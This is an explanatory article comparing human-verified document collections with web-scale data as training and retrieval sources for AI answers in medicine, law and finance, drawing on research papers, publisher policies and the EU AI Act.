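# Human-verified document collections and web-scale data: which gives more accurate AI answers in medicine, law and finance

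## What is being compared: document collections, their uses and their errors

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, use documents in two ways to answer questions about medicine, law and finance. Developers train a model on a body of text, and what it learns stays in the model. Many products also let the model search a set of documents when a user asks a question. For either purpose, developers can use a small collection that people have checked or a very large one that software has gathered from the web.

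The highest approved weekly dose of Wegovy, the injected weight-loss drug, was 2.4 mg in the United States until March 2026, when the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved a dose of 7.2 mg. The Washington Examiner's *FDA greenlights higher-dose GLP-1 obesity shots* (2026) reported the decision on 19 March. The British regulator had already approved 7.2 mg on 6 January, as three injections of 2.4 mg and only for patients with obesity, according to the MHRA's *Medicines regulator approves up to 7.2mg dose of semaglutide (Wegovy)*. So for about ten weeks, 2.4 mg was still the correct maximum in the United States but was out of date in Britain.

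An AI system can get this wrong at several points. Its collection may hold nothing newer than 2025. The system may fail to find the FDA's announcement even when the collection holds it, or may find a page with the wrong number. It may find the right page but present 7.2 mg as the starting dose, which would be dangerous. Or it may find nothing and rely on its training, which for many models ended before the change.

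### Two kinds of collection

A verified collection is a set of documents that people have checked in one or both of two ways. They may have compared the text with its original to make sure the file matches the page. Or they may have judged the document's authority, meaning whether it comes from a source professionals would rely on, such as a regulator, a court or a medical journal. Both checks are harder when nobody has recorded where a document came from. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) lists incomplete and unreliable metadata, along with the cost of digitizing paper records, among the obstacles to building openly licensed training sets.

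A web-scale corpus holds billions to trillions of words from web pages. Developers usually start with pages collected by the Common Crawl foundation. Software then removes duplicates, applies rules of thumb and often runs a quality filter, which scores pages and keeps those above a threshold. In a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Wettig, Lo and colleagues counted about 18,500 sites with more than a thousand documents each and 14.7 million sites with fewer (*Organize the Web*, 2025). Nobody reads a whole collection of this size, and the recent multi-trillion-token sets they discuss come with no summary of their contents. FineWeb-Edu, one of the two quality filters in their experiments, predicts how educational a larger language model would rate a page, so a clear, well-organized page that gives an outdated drug dose could score very well.

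Either kind of collection can serve as a training corpus, the text a model learns from, or as a retrieval corpus, the documents a system searches when it answers. An error in a document causes different harm depending on which way the collection is used.

### What a model learns from its training corpus

In training, software cuts the text into tokens and the model predicts each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, style and many facts. It does not store the documents as editable files, so a developer cannot correct a wrong dose by editing one.

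How reliably a language model recalls a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from plausible wrong ones. Where facts follow a pattern, as spelling does, a model can learn to sort well, so the minimum error rate in writing is low. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can tell a person's birthday from the 364 wrong dates only if the training text included it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

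Their proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Checking a training corpus therefore removes one cause of wrong answers, but a model can still get wrong the facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. An amended dose or a minor appellate ruling seems much closer to that kind of fact than to a spelling rule. The bound applies to models that have just finished this first stage of training, and a model can avoid it by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests penalize that answer, which pushes developers towards models that guess.

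Continued pretraining falls between training from scratch and searching at the time of the question. A developer takes an existing general model and trains it further, in the same way, on text from one field. This works poorly with a small verified collection. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) write in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied restatements of each fact, and a good textbook states most things once. The medical and legal models in their survey used between 14.9 billion and 520 billion tokens of field-specific text, while their own test collection of 265 articles and short books had 1.3 million.

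Training directly on those 1.3 million tokens did little, so they used a language model to enlarge the collection. The model listed the people, places and concepts in each document, then wrote new passages about how pairs and triplets of them related, producing 455 million tokens. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on this text and then tested it on questions about the books without giving it access to them. It achieved 80% of the accuracy gain that access to the books would have brought. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses the same method and gives the same reason, that plain continued pretraining on a small corpus is ineffective.

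A 350-fold expansion creates a problem for a verified collection, because nearly all the training text is then machine-written and no person has checked it. Yang and colleagues kept the source document in the model's context while it wrote, which reduces the risk of invented facts but does not replace a human check.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that a model may answer a question correctly at one stage of training and wrongly at a later one. The paper therefore measures recall as a function of how many times a fact has occurred, without setting a fixed point at which the model has "learned" it.

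### What happens when a system looks something up

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds relevant passages for the model to answer from, without changing the model's parameters. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) gives a small example. Butler and Butler converted the Criminal Charge Book of the Judicial College of Victoria, a reference work that Australian criminal lawyers use daily, to plain text and cut it into 4,876 passages of at most 512 tokens. An embedding model turned each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings got similar lists. The same model converted each question, and the system picked the passages whose numbers were closest to the question's. A language model then received the question and those passages and wrote the answer.

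The advantage of a checked collection is that an editor can update it without training the model. Once the editor replaces the old Wegovy label with the new one, the next user's answer can be based on the new label. The information needs to appear only once in the collection, provided that the system finds it.

Finding the right document is difficult because closeness in meaning is only a stand-in for usefulness. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts examine every stage of a typical system on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. On average, 21.8% of the 16 top-ranked passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. Together, the passages covered 40.7% of the facts that a good answer needed. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious,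 the system retrieved passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the smaller of the two models used them in its reply. In another case, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. The study was sound, but it had not examined safety, so it didn't support the answer.

### Four ways for a document to be wrong

Documents themselves go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different human check.

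The simplest error is a wrong or missing character. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns images of pages into text, might drop a decimal point and turn 2.4 mg into 24 mg. A person who compares the text with the original can catch this. A stricter check is double keying, in which two people independently type or check the same text and then resolve every difference.

Extracted text can also be missing passages or be out of order even when every remaining character is correct. In the Wegovy dosing schedule given by The Medical Letter, a drug bulletin, patients start at 0.25 mg a week and move to 0.5 mg in weeks 5 to 8, 1 mg in weeks 9 to 12, 1.7 mg in weeks 13 to 16 and 2.4 mg after that, with 7.2 mg possible four weeks later. If this schedule were in a table and the software read down the columns, the output would list all the weeks and then all the doses, without showing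 which dose goes with which weeks. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) describes similar errors in court records, where line numbers end up inside sentences and a prosecutor's words are attributed to another speaker. A proofreader checking word by word could miss all of these errors, so it is more useful to compare the extracted text with the original page for order and completeness.

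Other statements were already false when someone wrote them. Comparing a copy with the original doesn't catch these, because an accurate copy repeats them. Someone who knows the subject has to judge the content, or at least the publisher, and that judgment can also be wrong. For example, Humanity's Last Exam is a well-known test for AI models, and its makers describe it as the work of subject-matter experts. Butler and Butler reviewed its legal questions and judged most of them inappropriate, badly framed or wrongly answered.

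The last kind of error is a statement that was once true but no longer holds. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the US Supreme Court upheld a law under which the President could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The Court overruled that decision on 29 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The 1935 opinion is authentic and comes from the country's highest court, but even an accurate transcript of it now gives the wrong answer about current law. A reviewer could have correctly approved it the day before it was overruled. Similarly, when a company restates its accounts, last year's annual report becomes out of date.

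Someone has to keep tracking dates, amendments and later rulings to catch such documents. Koenecke and colleagues stress that the necessary information lies outside the text, so an overruled case may match a query better than the case that replaced it. Labeling a case "overruled" also does not fully settle whether its rule still applies. On the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court upheld the same kind of job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve.

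### A simple model of accuracy

A short formula puts these failures together for a system that uses retrieval:

P(right) = c·r·t·u + (1 − c·r)·b

Here c is coverage, the share of real questions whose answer is somewhere in the collection, and r is the chance that the system finds the passage when it is there. t is the chance that the passage is correct and current, and u is the chance that the model reads it correctly. The first term multiplies these four because a correct answer from the collection requires all of them. The second term covers questions for which the system finds no passage with the answer, and b is the chance that the model answers those correctly from its training.

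The values in this table are invented, to show how the parts interact.

| Collection | c | r | t | u | b | P(right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified collection | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.70 | about 89% |
| Open web | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.70 | about 84% |
| Verified collection, narrower | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.70 | about 81% |

With the verified collection, the system finds an answering passage for 76.5% of questions (0.85 × 0.90). It answers 72.6% of all questions correctly from those passages and another 16.5% from the model's training, for a total of 89.1%. The web covers more questions, but its answering passages are harder to find and more often wrong, so accuracy is five points lower. If the verified collection covers only half of the questions, the web gives more accurate results. With these numbers, the two are equally accurate when the verified collection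 covers about 64% of questions.

Rearranging the formula shows more:

P(right) = b + c·r·(t·u − b)

Retrieval helps only if an answer from a found passage is more reliable than the model's unaided answer. If the model's unaided accuracy, b, is 0.95, as for a strong model on textbook medicine, searching the web in this example lowers accuracy to about 90%, while using the verified collection barely changes it. Errors in the documents do the most harm when the model is already this good. If b is zero, as for a dose approved after training ended, accuracy is 69% with the web, 73% with the verified collection and 43% with its narrow version. Gaps in a collection matter most for new facts like this.

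Butler and Butler provide real figures to compare with the invented ones. They wrote 100 questions from passages in their law book, so c is 1, and t is close to 1 if one trusts the book. They changed only the embedding model and the language model, keeping the book, the questions and the rest of the system fixed. The best embedding model found the right passage for 86% of questions, and the other two for 52% and 53%. Answers were correct 93–95% of the time with the best embedding model and 73–77% with the others. Switching between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 changed the average by less than two points. Butler and Butler work at Isaacus, the company that makes the best embedding model, which is a reason for some caution about the size of the gap.

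The formula fits these results fairly well. With u = 1 and b = 0.5, it gives GPT-5.2's exact scores for two of the three embedding models (93% and 76%), but it gives 76.5% for the third, where the actual score was 73%. So even with an edited book that contained every answer, the search step alone changed the score by up to 20 points.

The formula makes three important simplifications. It treats the five quantities as independent averages, although the questions that a collection misses are likely to be obscure ones, on which b is also low. It assumes that a single passage decides the answer, but real systems give the model several, which may disagree. It also assumes that every false or outdated passage leads to a wrong answer, although a strong model may sometimes answer correctly despite one.

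The weakest assumption is that b is constant, because a failed search can make a model's answers worse than they would be with no search. Kim and colleagues found that, of the needed facts for which the system had retrieved no support, GPT-4o included 58.1% when it answered without retrieval and 56.4% with it. For the small Llama model, the figure fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. With ordinary retrieval, the newer GPT-5.4 lost 2.6 points of accuracy on medical question sets and 5.0 points on published clinical cases.

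The formula also leaves out refusals, though "I don't know" and a wrong dose are very different outcomes for a patient. Retrieval changes how often models refuse. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. These are old models, and the rates will have changed since. Many of the extra answers in that experiment were right, but when the retrieved text was not enough to settle the question, the models often answered wrongly instead of declining.

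## The case for human-verified collections

The fullest case for verified collections comes from companies that sell them. In law, the best known are Thomson Reuters, which owns the research database Westlaw, and its rival LexisNexis. In medicine, Wolters Kluwer publishes UpToDate, a reference work for practicing doctors, and OpenEvidence offers an AI search tool limited to medical literature. Most of what follows about editorial work comes from the publishers' own policies and marketing, which are better evidence of what the companies promise than of how well they deliver it.

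### How clinical editors work

UpToDate covers more than 25 medical specialties and, according to a company brochure, has more than 7,000 authors and section editors. According to UpToDate's *Editorial Policy*, an editor-in-chief supervises each specialty and recruits section editors, who find expert clinicians to write the topics. A deputy editor, a physician on the company's staff, works with the author. At least two physicians review each topic, and anonymous peer reviewers also read some of them. UpToDate's *Conflict of Interest policy* bars deputy editors from having active financial ties relevant to the topics they edit.

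Editors continually read more than 450 journals, along with regulators' reports and other sources, and revise an entry when new information affects it rather than on a fixed timetable. A revision also triggers a review of any shorter guides that draw on the same entry. This process would handle the new Wegovy dose well if an editor noticed the FDA's announcement quickly, but the policy sets no deadline. Among other clinical publishers, PEPID reports updating about 44% of its content every quarter. According to Healthwise, which republishes the US National Cancer Institute's summaries, six boards of cancer specialists review and update them every month.

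UpToDate's editors also grade their treatment and screening recommendations, using a number for the strength of the recommendation and a letter for the quality of the evidence. A 1A recommendation is strong and based on consistent, well-run randomized trials or similarly overwhelming evidence, while a 2C recommendation is weak and based on observational studies or seriously flawed trials. Most recommendations are weak (Grade 2). Where no systematic evidence exists, the experts still make recommendations based on clinical experience and their understanding of the disease, so an entry that passes every review may still be informed opinion.

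UpToDate does not allow outside contributors to use generative AI to write or maintain entries, though its staff may use approved tools for jobs such as assigning keywords and sorting editorial alerts. A developer who used the method of Yang and colleagues to expand UpToDate for training would add the kind of machine-written text that this rule keeps out.

### How legal editors work

Court opinions and statutes come from official bodies, so legal publishers do much of their editorial work on the material that accompanies them. Westlaw adds annotations to statutes, a subject index called the Key Number System, and KeyCite, which warns readers when later events have weakened a case or may change a statute. Thomson Reuters' *Why source quality determines AI reliability in legal work* credits more than 1,200 "attorney-editors and legal specialists" with keeping the material current and relevant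 to the right jurisdiction. The company's *From authority to insight* counts 1,200 full-time attorney-editors, a slightly different claim because the first figure includes legal specialists. The company says it updates the material continuously but gives no schedule.

Other staff check the AI product. Deep Research, a tool in the company's CoCounsel Legal assistant, searches only Westlaw. Specialists with a background in legal editing keep 150 to 200 questions with vetted answers. Each time the team changes the model, it reruns the questions and the specialists grade the results. This is a sensible way to catch changes that make the system worse. But one specialist overstates the check in saying that customers' answers "are at least being vetted", since the graders examine test answers.

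Another specialist says in the same article that the company's AI "is being trained" on a select legal database rather than the whole internet. But searching Westlaw when a lawyer asks a question is retrieval, not training. A product can search only verified documents and still write its answers with a model trained largely on web pages.

Neither publisher describes checking text character by character against an original. A dermatologist quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Expert editors drive evidence-based medicine around the world* says that editors double-check every piece of information, but he means facts and their references. The publishers are therefore mainly arguing for checking that information is authoritative and up to date.

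### Errors in sources pass into answers

Thomson Reuters makes the strongest version of this argument, writing that the quality of AI results "depends entirely on where that AI gets its information". Colbert, who runs the litigation side of CoCounsel, argues in *If You Can’t Verify It, You Can’t Sign It* (2026) that a tool built on scraped web pages cannot determine whether a case is still good law or whether a legislature has amended a statute. Someone has to supply that information, and Westlaw pays people to do it. Koenecke and colleagues, academics with no database to sell, also consider this information critical.

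Under the formula in the previous section, the system would be right about 84% of the time if 93% of the passages in the hypothetical verified collection that answer the questions were correct and current. Raising that share to 99.9%, with nothing else changed, would bring accuracy to 89%. The gain would be smaller if the system often failed to find those passages, or if the model's training already let it recognize errors in them.

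"Entirely" is too strong, because Butler and Butler used the same edited law book throughout their experiment and accuracy still varied by up to 20 points with the search method. The example that opens Thomson Reuters' article also fits its argument poorly. Three lawyers in a lawsuit against Walmart relied on cases that did not exist, and admitted that an AI tool had made them up. A court fined them $5,000 in February 2025. A model can invent a citation without copying it from a faulty document, so cleaning the documents would not necessarily prevent this. The lawyers would have caught the problem by checking that every cited case existed, which they could have done on a free court website.

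### Professionals have to defend their answers

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for everything in it. Colbert argues that lawyers therefore can't stand behind a draft unless they can trace a statement to its source, check that the source is still good law, and inspect the reasoning that connects the two.

CoCounsel's features follow these steps. Deep Research shows its work as it runs, and KeyCite flags doubtful authorities. A "citation ledger" records each source and confirms that the system read it. Since February 2026, the Verify function has listed each assertion in a research report beside the relevant passages. Doctors can check UpToDate in a similar way, since its topics cite the studies behind them and link to abstracts.

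This is a strong argument for citing sources, and it applies to retrieval. Checking a training corpus does not make an answer traceable, because the model's parameters do not record which document a statement came from.

Traceability is a much weaker argument for checking every character. Suppose OCR has turned 2.4 mg into 24 mg in the text that the system searches. A doctor who follows the citation will still see the right dose if the link opens the original label rather than the extracted text. A system that stores page images or links to the regulator's site can therefore be traceable even if its text contains errors. Proofreading still helps when readers don't check the source, and it can help the system find the page.

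A system that searches the open web can link to a court's own copy of an opinion, so traceability does not require a paid database. The record that a paid database's editors keep of how later courts treated the opinion is harder to replace, because the opinion itself cannot contain that history.

All of this assumes that the reader can judge the source. Koenecke and colleagues point out that members of the public usually can't assess legal advice the way they could assess a list of restaurants, and conclude that tools for them need to be more trustworthy. A link to a statute may be little protection for a tenant facing eviction, so somebody has to do more of the checking before the tenant asks.

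### A rare error can cost more than many refusals

A lawyer may lose half an hour looking up a point that an AI tool declines to answer, but a client may lose the case if the tool gives the wrong filing deadline. Koenecke and colleagues note that bad legal advice can lead to severe financial loss or even prison. On this view, a collection that covers fewer questions can be the better choice, as long as the system declines the rest.

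A system should decline to answer when its chance of being wrong is greater than R/W, where R is the harm from a refusal, W is the harm from a wrong answer, and a correct answer is assumed to do no harm. If a wrong answer is 100 times as harmful as a refusal, the system should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1%.

We can compare two products the same way. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a cautious product declines 25 and gets 1 wrong, while a bolder one declines 5 and gets 4 wrong. The total harm is 25R + W for the cautious product and 5R + 4W for the bolder one. The cautious product is less harmful if one wrong answer does more harm than about seven refusals, which seems likely for drug doses but much less certain for a first look at an unfamiliar area of law.

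The argument for verified collections is weak where it assumes that the system will decline to answer when it should. In the experiment by Joren and colleagues, models often answered wrongly when the retrieved text was insufficient. Restricting the collection doesn't fix this by itself. The developer also has to make the system detect when its documents don't contain enough to answer a question. A refusal may also do more harm than the loss of half an hour, since a user who gets no answer may ask a less careful chatbot.

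UpToDate's policy also partly weakens the argument. Some medical references make no recommendation when good studies are lacking, but UpToDate makes one whenever it can, because doctors still have to decide what to do. It grades its recommendations to show how far to trust them. An AI system that turned a 2C suggestion into an unqualified instruction would lose that warning, even if it copied the treatment correctly.

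### A named editor can correct a mistake

Each UpToDate topic shows its contributors' names, affiliations and financial disclosures. Readers can send comments to the editors, who review them and make changes where necessary, so a doctor who notices a wrong dose knows whom to tell. A web page may have no author, or an author who stopped maintaining it years ago. In a web-scale corpus, the same mistake may also appear on hundreds of copied pages.

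Such a correction helps a system that looks things up, but it does not change what a model has already learned. An editor can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices.

Being able to correct an error is different from being liable for it. Colbert tells lawyers that they remain responsible for work they do with AI, and UpToDate relies on clinicians to judge whether a recommendation suits the patient. In both cases the publisher maintains the source, and the professional is responsible for how it is used. The argument is still good, but it supports having a maintainer for each document more than any particular method of checking. A regulator that keeps its own drug labels up to date on a public website meets much of the same need.

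### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets a data standard that sounds close to the publishers' position. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The data used to train, validate and test such a system must suit its intended purpose and adequately represent the people or situations it will deal with. The data must also be "free of errors and complete", though only "to the best extent possible". Developers must have suitable practices for handling data, including its origin, cleaning and updating, and must identify data gaps that would prevent compliance.

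Article 10 sets a demanding standard, but it does not require perfect data or human checking. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which has no legal force, makes the rule sound absolute by leaving out "to the best extent possible".

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, keeping the wording on errors but postponing the date from which the rule applies. The rule will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include assisting judges, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Commission can also limit Article 10 for Annex I products where another EU law gives equivalent protection.

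Many research tools will fall outside the high-risk class. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples. A system that analyzes the facts of a case and suggests to a judge how precedents apply is high-risk. A public case-law database with natural-language search and summaries is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that lawyers use are outside this category, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

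Even for a high-risk system, Article 10 probably does not cover the retrieval corpus. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and input data as data that a system receives or acquires and then uses to produce an output. Retrieved passages are input data under these definitions, and Article 10 sets no standard for input data. If a developer also trained the model on the same documents, Article 10 would apply to them as training data. So a high-risk medical assistant that searched unchecked web pages would not breach Article 10 for that reason alone, although the Act's separate accuracy requirement would still apply.

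## The case for web-scale data, alone or with approved sources

Two other camps agree that professionals need reliable answers but think that training a model on a very broad range of text matters more than having people check that text. One camp holds that a large general-purpose model, searching the open web if necessary, will beat any specialized system. The other would also train the model on web-scale data but let it consult only approved sources when it answers.

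### The bitter lesson

The case for web-scale data goes back to Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training programs by trial and error), concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually work best. Chess researchers spent years building human understanding of the game into their programs, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in expert knowledge helped at first, but then progress leveled off and a more general method did better.

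In medicine, scale and reasoning across many fields may matter more than tuning to one. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes how newer, larger general models overtook medically trained ones without any special medical training. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi says that general models often outperform smaller custom-built ones once they are large enough to take in data from specialist fields. After NYU researchers found that general models beat two clinical tools on medical tests, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), called the result unsurprising.

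*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. In blind comparisons, physicians preferred the clinical tool OpenEvidence to three general models, although OpenEvidence supplied most of the questions and ran the surveys.

Their more basic reply is that Sutton was writing about methods, not documents. A Go program can play against itself and learn from the results, but a model can learn that the FDA approved a 7.2 mg dose in March 2026 only from a document, however much computing it uses. Sutton also wanted systems that make discoveries themselves, instead of ones that "contain what we have discovered", and a web page is as much a record of human discoveries as an UpToDate entry is. His essay is a good reason to expect large general models to reason better, but it offers little guidance on which documents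 they should use.

### How noisy pages can teach correct facts

A better argument for web-scale training is statistical. Suppose that 25 pages answer the same question, that each has a 0.7 probability of being right, and that their errors are independent. The probability that at least 13 of them, a majority, are right is about 98%. It is 90% with nine pages and 84% with five. So a model trained on a collection in which 30% of the statements are wrong could in principle be wrong only about 2% of the time, without anyone checking a page.

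Training can work like a vote because a model learns to give each possible next word a probability close to its share in similar texts. If 70% of pages give one dose, the model gives that dose a probability of roughly 70%. If a developer sets the model to always choose the most probable word, it will give the majority's answer. *Transcendence* (2024) proves that this setting produces a majority vote, and gives the example of a chess model that outperformed the players whose games it had learned from.

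Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested the idea on facts. They invented a network of people, places and other things so that GPT-2, the small model they used, could not already know the answers. They then simulated 100 writers who each had only 20% of the facts right and whose mistakes were random and independent. After training on these writers' text, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable word. When it picked words in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single writer. The correct answer did not need to come from a majority of writers, because the wrong answers were spread over so many names that few writers gave any one of them.

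Abreu and colleagues show that a model can also do better than its sources when the writers who are more accurate on a topic produce more of the text about it. This condition seems plausible for civil procedure, which few people other than lawyers write about, but less plausible for weight-loss injections, which sellers and patients write about as well as doctors.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when texts conflict, models learn more readily from formal writing with few spelling errors, and that this preference is clearer in larger models. This should favor regulators and journals over forum posts, but it would also favor a polished advertisement. It is also a reason to proofread verified collections, since models might learn less than they should from a sound textbook full of OCR errors.

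### When pages copy one another

The 98% figure depends on the pages making independent mistakes. If the 25 pages are five copies each of five originals, the majority is right 84% of the time. If they all copy one page, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single page. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share the same misconceptions.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training leads models to favor correct answers when wrong answers are equally common in the data. He trained small models on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solutions, compared with the 50% expected from frequency alone. When the errors followed one consistent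 false rule, the correct solutions got 49%, so the model did not meaningfully favor them. Three smaller models did not favor the correct solutions even when the errors were random.

These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones, and results from arithmetic may not apply to pharmacology. The models also slightly favored the truth over one false rule of a different kind, so consistency does not fully explain the results. Still, the experiment is a warning for medicine and law, where popular misconceptions tend to be consistent.

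Many pages can also become wrong at once, without copying each other, when a fact changes. Just after the FDA approved the higher Wegovy dose, almost every older page about the US maximum still listed 2.4 mg. If each of 25 pages has only a 30% chance of giving the new figure, the majority will be right less than 2% of the time. In this case, combining pages makes the answer less accurate, and one updated label is more reliable than all the old pages together. A general model can avoid the problem by searching for recent announcements, but then it is relying on retrieval rather than on what it learned from many pages in training.

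### Facts that appear on one or two pages

Voting cannot help when only one or two pages state a fact. Two pages that are each right 70% of the time are both right in 49% of cases and disagree in 42%. Choosing at random when they disagree adds another 21%, for a total of 70%, the same as with one page.

The model may also fail to learn the fact at all. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% with about 10 such documents to over 55% with about 10,000. To test for cause and effect, they retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the well-covered questions clearly fell. They doubted that more crawling would help much, because facts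 that were rare in one of the five collections they compared were usually rare in the others too.

Models have improved much since then, but they still make mistakes on rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. In their main analysis of 16 models, model size and the amount of scholarly work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in reference quality.

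In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished the facts a model has stored from those it can recall. They gave models the opening of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether the models could supply the fact that came next, then asked about the same fact in other ways. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25–33% without step-by-step reasoning. The gap in recall between popular and rare facts often exceeded 25 percentage points. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. This is encouraging for the use of web-scale data, because newer models may get more out of the same text. But developers tend to favor Wikipedia in training, so results would probably be worse for a text such as a county ordinance.

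Recalling part of an answer may not be enough. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested whether models recalled all, some or none of the verified answers to 1,094 questions about rare facts. The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, recalled none of the answers on only 8.5% of questions, but all of them on just 32%. A lawyer who learns of only two of the three exceptions to a rule could still give a client the wrong advice.

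Checking the training corpus cannot solve the problem with rare facts, because the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved applies even to error-free text. That is a reason to look up rare facts. A general model can do so on the open web, but its answer then depends on whichever page it finds, without a large number of other pages to outweigh a mistake.

### Common drug doses and obscure statutes

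The usual dose of a common drug, the elements of negligence and the formula for a price-earnings ratio appear on many web pages. For such questions the averaging argument is convincing, as long as the answer hasn't changed recently and the pages don't all share the same mistake. The argument is weaker for an obscure state statute, the dose of a rarely used drug or a footnote in a small company's accounts, which may have only one official source and a few copies.

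*Fact or Guesswork?* (2025) traces much of models' weakness in medical knowledge to rare terms, such as swallow syncope (fainting on swallowing) and the steroid fluprednisolone. In law, *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models on state labor statutes using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and wrongly included answers. Without search, scores ranged from 0.32 for Louisiana to 0.59 for Mississippi. When the models could search the state's legal code, scores ranged from 0.52 for Virginia to 0.81 for Arkansas. Access to the official text helped a lot, but models with search still made many errors, and the paper does not explain why scores differed between states.

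A collection that experts compile by hand can also miss obscure provisions, which is where averaging fails. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that a research system built around the structure of statutes scored 83% on questions about unemployment law in all 50 states. When the researchers checked its apparent mistakes against the codes, many turned out to be correct answers based on provisions that federal agency experts had overlooked, and the score rose to 92%.

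### One corpus for every field

Web-scale data is also cheaper, because a developer can collect it once and use it for every subject. Wettig and colleagues sorted a single web crawl into 24 topics, including health, and trained models on different mixtures of them. A developer can use this method to increase the share of health pages without hiring doctors. UpToDate's thousands of contributors cover only medicine, and a legal publisher needs a separate staff. Publishers can reply that they already pay their editors to serve human readers, so using the same material for AI costs much less than creating it from scratch.

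General models also improve quickly. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, December 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The journal version, published in June 2026, used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and that same month Feng and colleagues were already reporting on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If a company spends a year training a medical model on top of an existing one, the next general release may overtake it. *BRIDGE* (2025) found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts on clinical text. It attributed this partly to outdated base models and partly to training data that came mainly from biomedical literature rather than patient records. Some newer medical models, such as MedGemma-27B, showed promise.

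This argument is strong against training a separate model for each field but weak against verified retrieval. Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* that retrieval needs little computing power, while further training needs large amounts of computing power and data. A publisher can keep its collection and use a new model with it, as Thomson Reuters already does with CoCounsel.

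### Web-trained models with approved sources

These arguments lead fairly naturally to the mixed view that developers should train a model on the widest range of text they can get, since breadth improves reasoning and averages out many scattered errors. When the model answers a professional question, it should search only sources that people have approved, since its answer about a new or rare fact may depend on a single document.

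In the earlier formula, broad training raises b, the model's accuracy without a useful passage, and u, its chance of reading a passage correctly. The approved list raises t, the chance that the passage is right, but may lower coverage, c, which matters less with a better model. In the invented example from the first section, the narrow verified collection gave 81% accuracy and the open web 84%. If b rises from 0.70 to 0.85 and nothing else changes, the narrow collection gives 89% and the open web 88%. Broad training doesn't help with facts newer than the model, so the approved list still has to contain them.

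Approving a source also takes less work than checking its documents. A hospital can approve the FDA's website once, and new drug labels then become available without further review. The publishers reply that approving a website does not verify its pages, which may include overruled opinions such as *Humphrey's Executor*.

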